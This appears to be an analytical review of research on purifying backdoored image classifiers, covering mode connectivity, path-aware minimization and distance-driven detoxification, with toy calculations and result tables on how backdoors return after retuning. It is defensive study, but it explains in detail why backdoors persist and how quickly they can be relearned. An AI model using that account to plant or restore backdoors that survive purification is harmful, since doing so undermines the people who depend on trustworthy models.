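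"Two basins" is a loose description of the second case, because only one of the two models is in a basin, whichever labels the triggered images are given. A basin is a region of low loss, and the purified model has a high backdoor loss, so its end of the line is more like a plateau above the basin. If the triggered images are given their true labels instead, the purified model is in a basin and the backdoored one is outside.

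The word "barrier" has the same problem. Min and colleagues report significant error barriers between the purified models and the backdoored one, but a path from low loss to high loss only has to rise, without a peak in between. The standard formula for a barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) also gives, is meant for two ends with about equal loss, and here the two losses are as far apart as they can be.

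Whether a path has a barrier depends on the definition. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, measure how far the loss rises above that of the path's higher-loss end, so a steady climb to the purified end has no barrier. Lubana and colleagues draw a straight line between the loss values at the two ends and count any loss above it as a barrier. By their definition, a steady climb still has no barrier, but an early jump does.

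### What the t axis measures

The toy model makes it possible to check what the curves can show. There the backdoor works when the attacker's score b is above 4, and the backdoored model has b = 10. If purification lowers the score to b₁, the score on the line is 10 − (10 − b₁) · t, and it reaches 4 at

t = 6 / (10 − b₁)

The table adds a third purified model, at b₁ = −40, to the shallow and deep ones. The last column shows the result of the toy retuning attack, with the same step size of 0.5.

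| Purified score b₁ | t where the backdoor returns | Score at that point | Distance past the boundary | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.92 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| −40 | 0.12 | 4 | 44 | 90 |

All three lines cross into the backdoored region at the same weight, b = 4. The values of t differ because the axis always runs from 0 to 1, whether purification moved b by 6.5, 10 or 50. A curve of this kind therefore shows the ratio of the purified model's distance past the boundary to the backdoored model's distance from it, which is (1 − t)/t. A purified model whose backdoor returns at t = 0.5 is as far from the boundary as the backdoored model, and one whose backdoor returns at t = 0.2 is four times as far.

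For the same three models, the standard formula gives a barrier of 50 points each, and measuring from the worse end gives zero each. Only the definition of Lubana and colleagues separates them, at 8, 40 and 88 points, and in the toy model this number is 100 · (1 − t). So when backdoor error climbs from one end to the other, the position of the climb is informative, but the existence of a "barrier" is not.

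This reading partly supports the account of Min and colleagues. When several methods purify the same backdoored model, a lower t means a wider margin, and in the toy model a wider margin means more retuning. Comparisons between different backdoored models are less reliable. If a stronger backdoor starts at b = 100 and purification lowers it to 0, it returns at t = 0.96. That looks worse than the shallow model's 0.92, but the stronger backdoor takes ten steps to relearn, while the shallow model takes two. An average over four attacks combines the curves of four backdoored models whose starting strengths may differ.

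The curves also don't show how far a purified model's weights are from the backdoored model's. Min and colleagues describe purified models as close to the backdoored one or deviating from it, but they report no weight distances. Suppose two purified models both lower b from 10 to 0, and one also moves 100 units in a direction that doesn't affect the trigger. Their distances from the backdoored model are 10 and about 100.5, yet both regain the backdoor at t = 0.6.

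Reporting the distances would help, but *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from language models, points out that total distance measures only the size of an update. For a model to resist relearning, its update should also be concentrated on the weights that matter for the unwanted knowledge and avoid those that matter for everything else.

Retuning also doesn't have to follow the line. Gradient descent on a thousand images moves in the direction that reduces the loss on those images fastest, which may or may not be toward w₀. In a related experiment in *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget certain training images, which lowered accuracy on those images to around 50%. Fine-tuning on only the remaining images brought it back to nearly 100%. So ordinary training data can move a model back toward its old behavior,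 and most of the images in the retuning attack are of this kind. Measuring the angle between the retuning update and the direction of w₀ would show whether retuned models follow the line.

### Purified models that share a basin

Min and colleagues take the flat lines between purified models as a sign that these models are all in the same basin. In the toy model, these lines have to be flat, because every purified model has b below 4, and so does any mixture of two of them. The backdoor doesn't return anywhere on the line between the shallow model at 3.5 and the extreme one at −40, although the shallow model relearns it in two steps and the extreme one in ninety.

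Retuning brought BTI-DBF's backdoor back even though the line from it to the robust true-trigger model is flat. Min and colleagues remark that this line looks much like the true-trigger model's own curve. They attribute the backdoor's return to BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers, which don't capture every feature of the real ones.

Cheng and Amiri found something similar in language models that had unlearned part of their training text. They count two such models as connected if loss along the path between them stays low on the text to be kept and high on the text to be forgotten. A barrier on the forgotten text is therefore a sudden drop in loss, which is also the kind of failure to look for between two purified classifiers. With one unlearning method, a path between two models was fairly smooth by the usual measures of remembering and forgetting, but a measure of privacy leakage swung between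 −100 and +100 along it. Models in the same basin can differ greatly in properties that the basin's loss doesn't measure, such as resistance to retuning.

They also tested models along the straight line between the original weights and the unlearned ones. The model behaved much like the original for a good part of the way, and strong forgetting set in only past a threshold. Word-for-word recall of the text fell earlier than knowledge of its content. The point where a behavior seems to disappear can therefore depend on what is measured, which is a reason for caution with curves that use only ASR.

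### Removal or over-correction

In the toy model, a network that never had a backdoor also has b = 0. A model at −40 is far below that. The trigger counts strongly against the attacker's class, so the model is still very sensitive to it. Purification with the true trigger might have produced this active resistance.

Taken literally, the toy formula points that way, since a backdoor that returns at t = 0.2 corresponds to b₁ = −20. But the formula assumes that the score changes in proportion to t. In a real network the trigger's signal passes through many layers, and interpolation weakens all of them together. Suppose the signal passes through four layers and purification reduces each layer's response to it to zero. Halfway along the line, each layer passes on half of the signal, so only a sixteenth gets through. The score is then

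b(t) = 10 · (1 − t)⁴

The score ends at exactly 0, the same as for a network that never had a backdoor, and reaches 4 at t = 0.20. If purification changes only one of the four layers, the score also ends at 0 but reaches 4 at t = 0.60. The backdoor may therefore disappear early along the line because purification changed more layers, even without over-correction.

The training method also makes extreme over-correction unlikely. Training on triggered images with correct labels pushes b down, but the push weakens as b falls. At b = 0 it is below 2% of its full strength, and reaching −20 would take tens of billions of steps in the toy model. The defender also stamps the trigger on images chosen from the whole clean set. A random choice would include images of the attacker's class, and a network in which the trigger counted against that class would misclassify them.

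On ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning, the model purified with the true trigger did not consistently resist retuning better than a network that never had a backdoor. Min and colleagues' results across all networks, datasets and poisoning rates provide 25 such pairs. The model purified with the true trigger had the lower ASR after retuning in 17 of them, with an average of 1.95% against 2.45%. This is slight evidence of over-correction, but individual pairs differ by several percentage points in either direction.

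The test also uses too few poisoned images to detect a large difference, because both figures stay close to the minimum. In the toy model, networks at b = 0 and b = −40 both have an ASR of 0% after five steps, but after ten steps their ASRs are 100% and 0% respectively. Giving the true-trigger model ten BadNets images, enough to affect a clean model, would show whether it learns about as fast as the clean one, which would suggest removal, or much more slowly, which would suggest over-correction.

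### Connectivity as evidence of a shared mechanism

Saying that two models lie in the same basin suggests that they work in the same way, though Min and colleagues don't argue for this directly. They cite Lubana and colleagues only for the point that fine-tuning makes superficial changes, but Lubana and colleagues' earlier paper is the main attempt to connect the shape of the loss landscape with the features a network relies on.

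Lubana and colleagues define a network's mechanisms by the image attributes it is invariant to. They change one attribute at a time, such as the background, and call the network invariant to that attribute if its loss doesn't rise. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of attributes. A backdoored network and a clean one are dissimilar by this definition, because adding the trigger changes only the backdoored network's output.

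Their central conjecture is that if two networks with low loss on a dataset cannot be connected by a straight line in weight space without a loss barrier, even after reordering neurons, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. This does not imply that mechanistically dissimilar networks can never be connected this way.

They tested it with fine-tuning that closely resembles purification. They trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 images with boxes, then fine-tuned them on images without boxes for 100 epochs. With a small or medium learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, there was no barrier between the original and fine-tuned networks when measured on images with boxes, and both networks relied on the box. With a large rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned network no longer relied on the box.

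A barrier also appeared, even at small learning rates, when every image in the original training set had a box. Those networks had learned nothing about the pictures themselves, so fine-tuning had to build new features from scratch. A backdoored classifier, by contrast, already recognizes clean images well, so clean fine-tuning puts little pressure on its weights to change.

For a simple kind of network, Lubana and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture. The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron is either active or inactive on a given image. The argument has three steps:

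1. If the loss stays at zero along the whole line between two networks, then the same neurons must be active in both for every image.
2. When several attributes predict the label equally well, gradient descent finds a network that uses only the simplest.
3. A network that uses a complicated attribute needs more boundaries to separate the classes than one that uses a simple attribute, so its neurons switch on for different images.

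Two networks that use attributes of different complexity therefore can't have matching neurons, and a line between them must have a barrier. To check this, they trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on data with one simple and one complicated attribute. Networks trained with both available ignored the complicated one, and could be connected by a line without a barrier to networks trained on the simple attribute but not to those trained on the complicated one.

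The proof does not cover the case where the attributes are equally complex. For example, suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and both inputs always equal the correct answer in the training data. The weights (1, 0) use only the first input, and (0, 1) only the second. Every mixture (1 − t, t) also gives the correct answer, so there is no barrier between the two models even though they use different inputs. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear models but consider it mostly theoretical for networks trained in the usual way.

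*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) supports the general connection with evidence from language models. It found that linear connectivity between fine-tuned models can indicate that they share a strategy for unfamiliar text, on tasks such as recognizing paraphrases. It also found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights may fall into a few different basins, whereas image classifiers had seemed to stay in one.

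Later work sometimes states the claim in reverse. Cheng and Amiri cite Lubana and colleagues for the finding that linearly connected networks share internal mechanisms. They conclude that several unlearning methods handle forgotten text in a similar way, because their models have smooth lines to a model made by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on that text. But there may be a simpler explanation. If neither model can reproduce the text, a mixture of the two may well fail too, whatever mechanisms they use. The box experiments give the reversed claim some support, because the fine-tuned networks without a barrier behaved like their starting points, but those experiments measured the barrier on images that contained the box.

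For backdoors, the main difficulty is choosing the images. The conjecture applies to a dataset on which both networks have low loss. The box and the picture always indicated the same class, so networks that used either one could classify the same images correctly. A trigger usually indicates a different class from the picture, and the backdoored and purified models then give different answers. They agree on clean images, but these lack the trigger. The exception is triggered images that already belong to the attacker's target class, where the trigger and the picture indicate the same answer. A barrier on those images would be evidence of different mechanisms in the sense of Lubana and colleagues. Neither of the two error paths that Min and colleagues measured isolates those images.

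### Creating a barrier on purpose

If a barrier implies a different mechanism, then training a network to have a barrier between itself and its starting point should change its mechanism. Lubana and colleagues turned this idea into connectivity-based fine-tuning, which minimizes

total loss = clean loss + barrier term + (1/K) · invariance term

where K is the number of classes. Clean loss uses images without the misleading cue. For the barrier term, each step picks a random point on the line between the current network and the original one and measures the loss there on images with the cue. The term is the difference between that loss and a target of 1, so training raises the loss in the middle of the line, but not without limit. The invariance term compares the network's internal representation of each class, averaged over images with the cue, with the average over images without it, and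 pulls the two together.

They trained ResNet-18 on 47,500 images and kept 2,500 clean ones for fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent for CIFAR-10 with boxes on 60% of the training images. In the last column, the picture is random and only the box indicates the class, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

| Network | No box | Box present | Box position random | Picture random |
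|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| Trained only on the 2,500 clean images | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |

After plain fine-tuning, the network performs well on clean images but still classifies images by the box almost every time it appears. Connectivity-based fine-tuning nearly eliminates this reliance on the box and lowers clean accuracy by less than two points. The resulting network is also far more accurate than one trained on the clean images alone, so it keeps most of what the original network had learned about the pictures.

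The method was less successful on CIFAR-100, where the box's color and position together indicated the class. With boxes on 60% of the training images, the fine-tuned network scored 42.7% on images without the box and 65.0% on images with it. With boxes on 90%, it predicted the class indicated by the box 46% of the time when the picture was random. These figures contradict Lubana and colleagues' description of the resulting representations as completely invariant to the cue.

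They also removed each of the two extra terms in turn. Without the barrier term, the CIFAR-10 network in the table scored 93% with the box present, so it still relied on the box. Removing the invariance term caused a different failure on Dominoes, a dataset that joins each CIFAR-10 picture to a clothing image that reveals its class. With clothing cues on 80% of the training images, the network scored 71.3% without the cue and 20.1% with it, even though the cue indicated the correct class. The network had created the barrier by learning to avoid the class the cue indicated.

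This is the toy model's over-correction at b = −40, in a real network. A high barrier can come from a network that ignores a cue or from one that reacts against it, so the barrier height alone doesn't show which. For a backdoor, comparing accuracy on images of the attacker's class with and without the trigger would help tell the two apart.

Both added terms need images that contain the cue. Lubana and colleagues had these images because they planted the boxes themselves. A defender who wants to push a model away from its backdoor in the same way would need to use trigger inversion to approximate such images.

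## Path-aware minimization

Path-aware minimization (PAM) is a defense that Min and colleagues based on their interpolation results. It trains the backdoored model on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labeled. PAM computes each gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored weights, rather than at the current weights as in ordinary training. Training therefore succeeds only if the networks a short way back along the path also ignore the reconstructed trigger.

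PAM works at a fixed distance from the current weights and lowers the loss under correct labels, so it needs no target. The connectivity-based fine-tuning of Lubana and colleagues instead raises the loss at random points on the line back to the original network.

### The algorithm

PAM starts with trigger inversion, using BTI-DBF to make substitute triggered images from clean ones. The substitutes keep their correct labels, and PAM mixes them with unaltered clean images. Each update then has five steps:

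1. Draw a small batch from the mixture.
2. Subtract the current weights w from the backdoored weights w₀, which gives the direction back to the backdoored model.
3. Move a distance ρ in that direction, to the point w̃ = w + ρ · (w₀ − w) / ‖w₀ − w‖.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the batch at w̃.
5. Apply that gradient to the current weights: w ← w − η · ∇L(w̃), where η is the learning rate.

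The double bars denote the length of a vector, so dividing by ‖w₀ − w‖ fixes the size of the move at ρ however far training has already gone. PAM uses w̃ only to compute the gradient and then discards it. The objective is

minimize over w: average loss of the network w̃ on substitute and clean images

The update only approximates the gradient of this objective, because changing w also changes the direction from w to w₀. The exact gradient multiplies the part of ∇L(w̃) perpendicular to the path by 1 − ρ/‖w₀ − w‖ and leaves the part along the path unchanged. The printed algorithm omits this factor, which makes little difference once w is much farther than ρ from w₀.

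The formula for w̃ is also undefined at the algorithm's first step. The weights start at w₀, so w₀ − w is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Min and colleagues don't explain how they handled this, and they answered "No" to the conference checklist's question about open access to data and code. A common remedy is to add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the move zero and the first update an ordinary gradient step from the backdoored weights.

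Even with that remedy, w̃ is beyond the backdoored model for the first few updates, rather than between the backdoored and purified models as described. If the interpolation path has t = 0 at the backdoored weights w₀ and t = 1 at the current weights w, then w̃ is at t = 1 − ρ/‖w₀ − w‖, which is negative when w is closer than ρ to w₀. This is probably harmless, since the backdoor should work there too and the gradient should still push against it.

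### A safety margin in the toy model

In the toy model, b is the attacker's score and the true class scores 4. The defender's loss on a triggered image with the correct label is ln(1 + e^(b − 4)). Its slope, 1/(1 + e^(4 − b)), measures how strongly training pushes b down.

The shallow purified network at b = 3.5 already classifies the triggered image correctly, so its loss is only 0.47 and its slope 0.38. With ρ = 1, PAM instead evaluates the network at b = 4.5, where the backdoor still works, the loss is 0.97 and the slope is 0.62. PAM uses this larger slope to update the network at 3.5. With a step size of 0.5, one update lowers b to 3.19 and the next to 2.92. Once b is below 3, the network one unit closer to the backdoor also classifies the triggered image correctly.

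PAM in effect requires a safety margin of ρ in the direction of the backdoored model. Ordinary training that stops when the loss reaches 0.47 ends at b = 3.5. PAM that stops when the loss at w̃ reaches 0.47 ends at b = 2.5 with ρ = 1 and at b = 0 with ρ = 3.5. Retuning then restores the backdoor in two steps from b = 3.5, five from b = 2.5 and ten from b = 0.

Ordinary training could reach the same places if it ran longer. Starting from 3.5, it takes eight updates to bring b below 2.5, while PAM takes four. PAM is faster because it keeps making large updates where the ordinary gradient has started to shrink, which fits Min and colleagues' claim that existing methods converge too early.

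The toy model favors PAM in one respect, because only b can change. Suppose purification lowers b from 10 to 3.5 and also moves the weights 100 units in a direction that doesn't affect the trigger. The direction back to w₀ is then mostly irrelevant movement, and a step of ρ = 1 raises b by only 0.065. The trigger already fails to activate the backdoor at w̃, where the score is 3.565, so PAM requires almost no extra margin. The protection from a given ρ can therefore vary widely, depending on how much of the movement away from w₀ affected the backdoor.

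### Comparison with sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) also computes its gradient at a shifted point and applies it to the current weights. It chooses the shift differently:

| Method | Point where it computes the gradient |
|---|---|
| SAM | w + ρ · g / ‖g‖, where g is the loss gradient at w |
| PAM | w + ρ · (w₀ − w) / ‖w₀ − w‖ |

SAM shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the current batch fastest and uses the gradient there for the update, so it favors weights whose surroundings all have low loss. FT-SAM, the purification method from *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023), combines SAM with fine-tuning to shrink the weights of neurons involved in the backdoor. SAM needs two gradients per update, one to find the shifted point and one at that point. PAM needs only one but has to keep a copy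 of the backdoored weights.

On a triggered image in the toy model, the two shifts are identical, because raising b is the only way to raise the loss. In a real network they can differ greatly. Once a model classifies the substitute images well, most of the loss in a batch may come from a few difficult clean images. SAM then steps toward weights that do worse on those images, and this direction may be unrelated to the trigger. Whatever the batch contains, PAM steps toward weights where the backdoor is known to work.

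Because PAM resembles SAM, Min and colleagues tested whether SAM works as well with the same kind of substitute images. The table gives the ASR in percent before and after retuning for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Method | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF alone | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.80 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |
| BTI-DBF with SAM | 3.70 → 100 | 42.49 → 100 | 7.84 → 94.12 | 6.67 → 92.01 |
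| PAM | 1.14 → 3.90 | 1.67 → 2.69 | 1.24 → 3.31 | 4.92 → 8.31 |

After retuning, the ASR returned to between 92% and 100% with SAM but stayed between 2.69% and 8.31% with PAM. Clean accuracy before retuning was similar, at 91.7% to 93.0% with SAM and 92.1% to 93.3% with PAM, so PAM was more robust without a larger loss of accuracy.

The combination with SAM is a weak baseline, though. It left the Blended backdoor with an ASR of 42.49% before any retuning, compared with zero for BTI-DBF alone, and its ASR was also higher on the other three attacks. Min and colleagues chose PAM's step size separately for each attack but give no step size for SAM in this comparison. Better tuning of SAM might narrow the gap with PAM, but the gap is large.

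A more direct test of the path explanation would replace PAM's step with one of the same length ρ in a random direction and keep everything else the same. If that protected the model equally well, the benefit would come from training at a perturbed point rather than from the path back to the backdoor.

### Results by network and dataset

Min and colleagues tested PAM in the same settings as the other methods, for a total of 25 combinations of attack and setting. The ASR after retuning was below 10% in 23 of them and about 14% in the other two. The table gives average percentages over the attacks in each setting. BTI-DBF is the most useful comparison because PAM relies on BTI-DBF's substitute images.

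| Setting | ASR after retuning: BTI-DBF | PAM | True trigger | PAM's highest single attack | Clean accuracy, backdoored → PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 1% poisoning | 77.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 3.45 (SSBA) | 94.9 → 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 5% | 92.1 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 8.31 (LC) | 94.6 → 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% | 92.3 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 7.44 (Blended) | 92.0 → 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 5% | 89.6 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 14.23 (SSBA) | 94.1 → 92.4 |
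| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161, 5% | 68.1 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 9.39 (LC) | 89.6 → 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 5% | 58.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.95 (SSBA) | 78.8 → 75.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18, 5% | 61.2 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 14.26 (SSBA) | 73.1 → 68.2 |

PAM removed most of the vulnerability in every setting. Even where PAM did worst, it did far better than BTI-DBF, whose purified models regained an ASR of 69% for SSBA on ResNet-50 and 77% for SSBA on Tiny-ImageNet.

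PAM did not quite match purification with the true trigger. Over all 25 combinations, the average ASR after retuning was 4.1% with PAM, compared with 1.95% with the true trigger and 2.45% for networks that never had a backdoor. PAM ended above the never-backdoored network in 16 of the 25. Most of these differences are small, but the gaps were large for SSBA on ResNet-50 and on Tiny-ImageNet, where the never-backdoored network reached only 3.03% and 2.72% after retuning. The gap was smaller for BadNets on Tiny-ImageNet, at 7.81% for PAM and 0.76% for the never-backdoored network. These models therefore seem to have kept some of the backdoor's head start after PAM.

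Min and colleagues report an average ASR after retuning "lower than 4.5% across all three datasets", but their tables give an average of 7.48% for Tiny-ImageNet and a main average of 4.55% for CIFAR-10. The statement holds only if it refers to a single average over the three datasets, which is 4.3%.

They also describe the loss of clean accuracy as around 2%, which fits CIFAR-10, but the loss was 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. At 10% poisoning, average clean accuracy rose slightly, because the LC attack had lowered the backdoored model's accuracy to 85.8% and PAM raised it to 91.1%. Where accuracy fell, little of the loss came from the path-aware step, since PAM's average clean accuracy is within about 0.6 points of BTI-DBF's in every setting.

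Min and colleagues also interpolated between the backdoored weights and PAM's. Backdoor error stayed high along most of the line, much as it did for the model purified with the true trigger. They take this as further confirmation of their explanation, but PAM trains the model to behave correctly at a point on that line, so high error there mainly shows that the training worked. The retuning results are stronger evidence because PAM never trains against retuning. These results show that an intervention designed to move the model away from the backdoor along the path also makes the backdoor harder to restore.

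### Choosing the step size without the trigger

The protection depends on ρ. Min and colleagues varied ρ for the Blended attack on ResNet-18. The backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 94.77%. All figures except ρ are percentages.

| ρ | Clean accuracy before retuning | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
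| 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A larger ρ makes the model more robust, as the safety-margin account predicts, and also raises backdoor error along the path. Increasing ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces the ASR after retuning from 33.29% to 0.30% and lowers clean accuracy by two points. Most of the drop in ASR occurs by ρ = 0.5. The ASR before retuning is again a poor predictor of robustness. It differs by only 0.4 points between ρ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, while the ASR after retuning falls by almost three quarters.

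In the main experiments, ρ was 0.5 for Blended and SSBA, 0.9 for BadNets and LC, and 0.4 for every attack on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A defender can't choose ρ this way, because they don't know which attack produced the backdoor and don't have the trigger they would need to test different values by retuning.

Min and colleagues reply that a defender can monitor clean accuracy and choose ρ to keep it above a floor such as 92%, an approach they take from their earlier work on FST. For Blended, the largest tested ρ that meets this floor is 0.7, which gives an ASR after retuning of 2.62%, practically the same as their own choice of 0.5. Their BadNets and LC models, at ρ = 0.9, also stay just above the floor, with accuracies of 92.11% and 92.32%. So on ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning, the rule leads to settings about as good as the ones they used, at least for these three attacks.

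The rule takes more judgment to apply elsewhere. The DenseNet-161 models started below 91% accuracy, so they can't meet a floor of 92%. The defender has to decide how much accuracy to give up without knowing how much is enough to keep the backdoor from returning. On Tiny-ImageNet, Min and colleagues kept ρ at 0.4 to preserve accuracy, and SSBA's attack success rate still climbed back to 14%. A larger ρ might have prevented this, but the model had already lost almost five points of accuracy.

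Accuracy is also hard to measure precisely enough. With 1,000 validation images, an accuracy near 92% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The accuracies for ρ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.9 in the table differ by 0.13 points, so which of them passes could depend on chance.

The effect of a given ρ also varies between networks, because ρ is an absolute distance in weight space. ResNet-50 has more weights than ResNet-18, and its purified weights may end up at a different distance from w₀. Min and colleagues used the same values for all CIFAR-10 networks, so ρ = 0.5 may have been too small for SSBA on ResNet-50. But the model's clean accuracy was 92.36%, so a floor of 92% would have left little room to increase ρ.

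### Dependence on the reconstructed trigger

PAM uses the weights to choose the direction of its step, but it computes the gradient on the substitute images. If trigger inversion misses part of the backdoor, a step toward w₀ may not help. For example, suppose the real trigger activates two features that contribute u and v to the attacker's score, so that b = u + v. The reconstructed trigger activates only the feature that contributes u. In the backdoored model, u = v = 5.

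Ordinary training on the substitutes might lower u to 2.5. The substitutes then look safe, but the real trigger still scores 7.5 and the backdoor works. PAM with ρ = 1 lowers u to 1.5 at the same loss, which leaves the real score at 6.5. PAM never changes v, because v doesn't affect the loss on the substitutes and, since v hasn't moved, the direction back to w₀ has no component along it. PAM can therefore widen the margin only for the part of the backdoor that inversion found.

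In Min and colleagues' experiments, BTI-DBF alone brought the initial ASR below 6% in all 25 combinations, so PAM seems to have started from substitutes that already captured most of the backdoor. PAM does worse against attacks that are harder to reconstruct, which *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* attributes to PAM's reliance on BTI-DBF.

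## Why fine-tuning on clean images stalls, and distance-driven detoxification

Some methods avoid PAM's dependence on trigger inversion by training on clean images alone. The simplest, plain fine-tuning, often leaves the backdoor working. In one experiment in *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization*, 100 epochs of fine-tuning on 5% of the clean training images lowered the ASR of a Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 only from 97.71% to 82.22%.

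The toy model predicts this failure because its clean loss doesn't depend on the attacker's score b, so training on clean images never changes b. Likewise, the real network already fitted the clean images, so the gradients were small, and the size of the weights in its last convolutional layer hardly changed. The gradients were also no larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor than for the others.

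### Past the fine-tuned model

Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, tested what happens when the weights move further in the direction of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned networks with four backdoors: BadNets, WaNet, SSBA and Input-aware, which generates a separate trigger for each image. They used all the clean images they had, so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. They then followed the straight line from the backdoored weights w₀ through the fine-tuned weights w₁, at t = 1, to t = 2, which is twice as far from w₀ as w₁ is.

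For WaNet, SSBA and Input-aware, clean loss fell steadily up to t = 1 while backdoor loss stayed low and flat. Backdoor loss rose substantially only beyond t = 1, where ASR dropped and clean loss barely increased. Only BadNets had a backdoor loss that did not stay flat before t = 1.

Wei and colleagues conclude that plain fine-tuning gets trapped in a "backdoor region", which they define as the weights within some distance of w₀ whose backdoor loss is below a threshold. "Trapped" may be too strong. Suppose that fine-tuning in the toy model lowers b from 10 to 6, and the line continues at the same rate:

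| t | Attacker's score b | Backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.13 |

The score falls steadily, but the loss looks flat until t = 1 and then climbs. By t = 1, fine-tuning has covered two thirds of the distance to the boundary at b = 4, but ASR and backdoor loss show little of this progress. Fine-tuning may therefore have been moving in the right direction and stopped too soon. Plotting the attacker's score along the line would show whether this is what happened.

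Whether plain fine-tuning stalls also depends on the details of the run. With 10% poisoning and 5% of the clean images, Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning left an ASR of 1.72% for Input-aware and 17.10% for WaNet. *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* reports 65.85% for Input-aware and 1.26% for WaNet, with the same poisoning rate and network design.

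The learning rate matters too. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, fine-tuned a BadNets model trained on traffic signs. After fine-tuning, its ASR was still 93.31% with a learning rate of 0.005 but only 3.09% with 0.01, with almost the same clean accuracy. Larger steps usually move the weights farther, so this fits the idea that plain fine-tuning stops too close to where it started, though Pham and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved.

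### Does backdoor loss have to grow with distance?

Wei and colleagues support their observation with a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. They assume that the backdoored weights are a local minimum of backdoor loss, so the slope is zero and only the curvature remains:

backdoor loss at w(t) − backdoor loss at w₀ ≈ (t²/2) · dᵀHd, where d = w₁ − w₀

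H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and dᵀHd is the curvature in the direction d. At a minimum the loss can't curve downward in any direction, so dᵀHd is never negative (H is positive semi-definite). Wei and colleagues infer that backdoor loss grows roughly with the square of t. They describe this as a local approximation and leave a rigorous analysis to future work.

However, the curvature is zero in any direction that doesn't affect the trigger. Moving in such a direction increases the distance but never raises the backdoor loss.

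The approximation also holds only near w₀, while the observed rise occurs far along the line. In the toy example above, the curvature at b = 10 predicts a rise of 0.08 by t = 2, but the actual rise is 2.12.

The assumption about the slope is also doubtful. Training on poisoned data minimizes a weighted sum of clean loss and backdoor loss, so the two weighted slopes cancel at a minimum. With 10% poisoning, the slope of backdoor loss there is −9 times the slope of clean loss, so it is zero only if the clean slope is also zero. Otherwise, a small step that lowers clean loss raises backdoor loss in proportion to the step's size, even without curvature.

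The same expansion applies to clean loss, which the original training also minimized, so it does not explain why backdoor loss would rise first. A defender needs a direction in which backdoor loss rises while clean loss stays flat. The evidence that fine-tuning moves in such a direction comes from the measured curves for the four attacks.

### Maximizing the distance

Distance-driven detoxification (D3), the defense that Wei and colleagues built on these observations, looks for the weights farthest from the backdoored ones that still classify clean images well:

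maximize distance(w, w₀), subject to clean loss ≤ ε

It needs no trigger and no guess at the attacker's target class. Wei and colleagues made three changes to get it to work in practice:

- They measure the distance in only some of the layers, because a network that moves far from its old weights in every layer can overfit the small clean set. In the main experiments they use the last layer, which has 512 × 10 weights in their version of ResNet-18.
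- They hold the overall size of those weights fixed. Otherwise the method could double every weight in the last layer, which adds distance but leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged.
- They replace the cap on clean loss with a penalty, since enforcing the cap exactly would mean evaluating the whole clean set over and over.

With s for the selected weights and s₀ for their backdoored values, D3 solves

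minimize −‖s − s₀‖ + λ · max(0, clean loss − ε), with ‖s‖ = ‖s₀‖

By default, λ is 10 and ε is 0.1. While clean loss is below ε, training only pushes s away from s₀. Once the loss exceeds ε, the penalty also adjusts the whole network to recover accuracy. The push always points from s₀ toward the current s, so it moves the last layer farther in the direction it has already moved, much like extending the line to t = 2.

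Fixing the size of the weights has a consequence for what "distance" means. If s and s₀ both have length R, then

‖s − s₀‖² = 2R² − 2 · (s · s₀)

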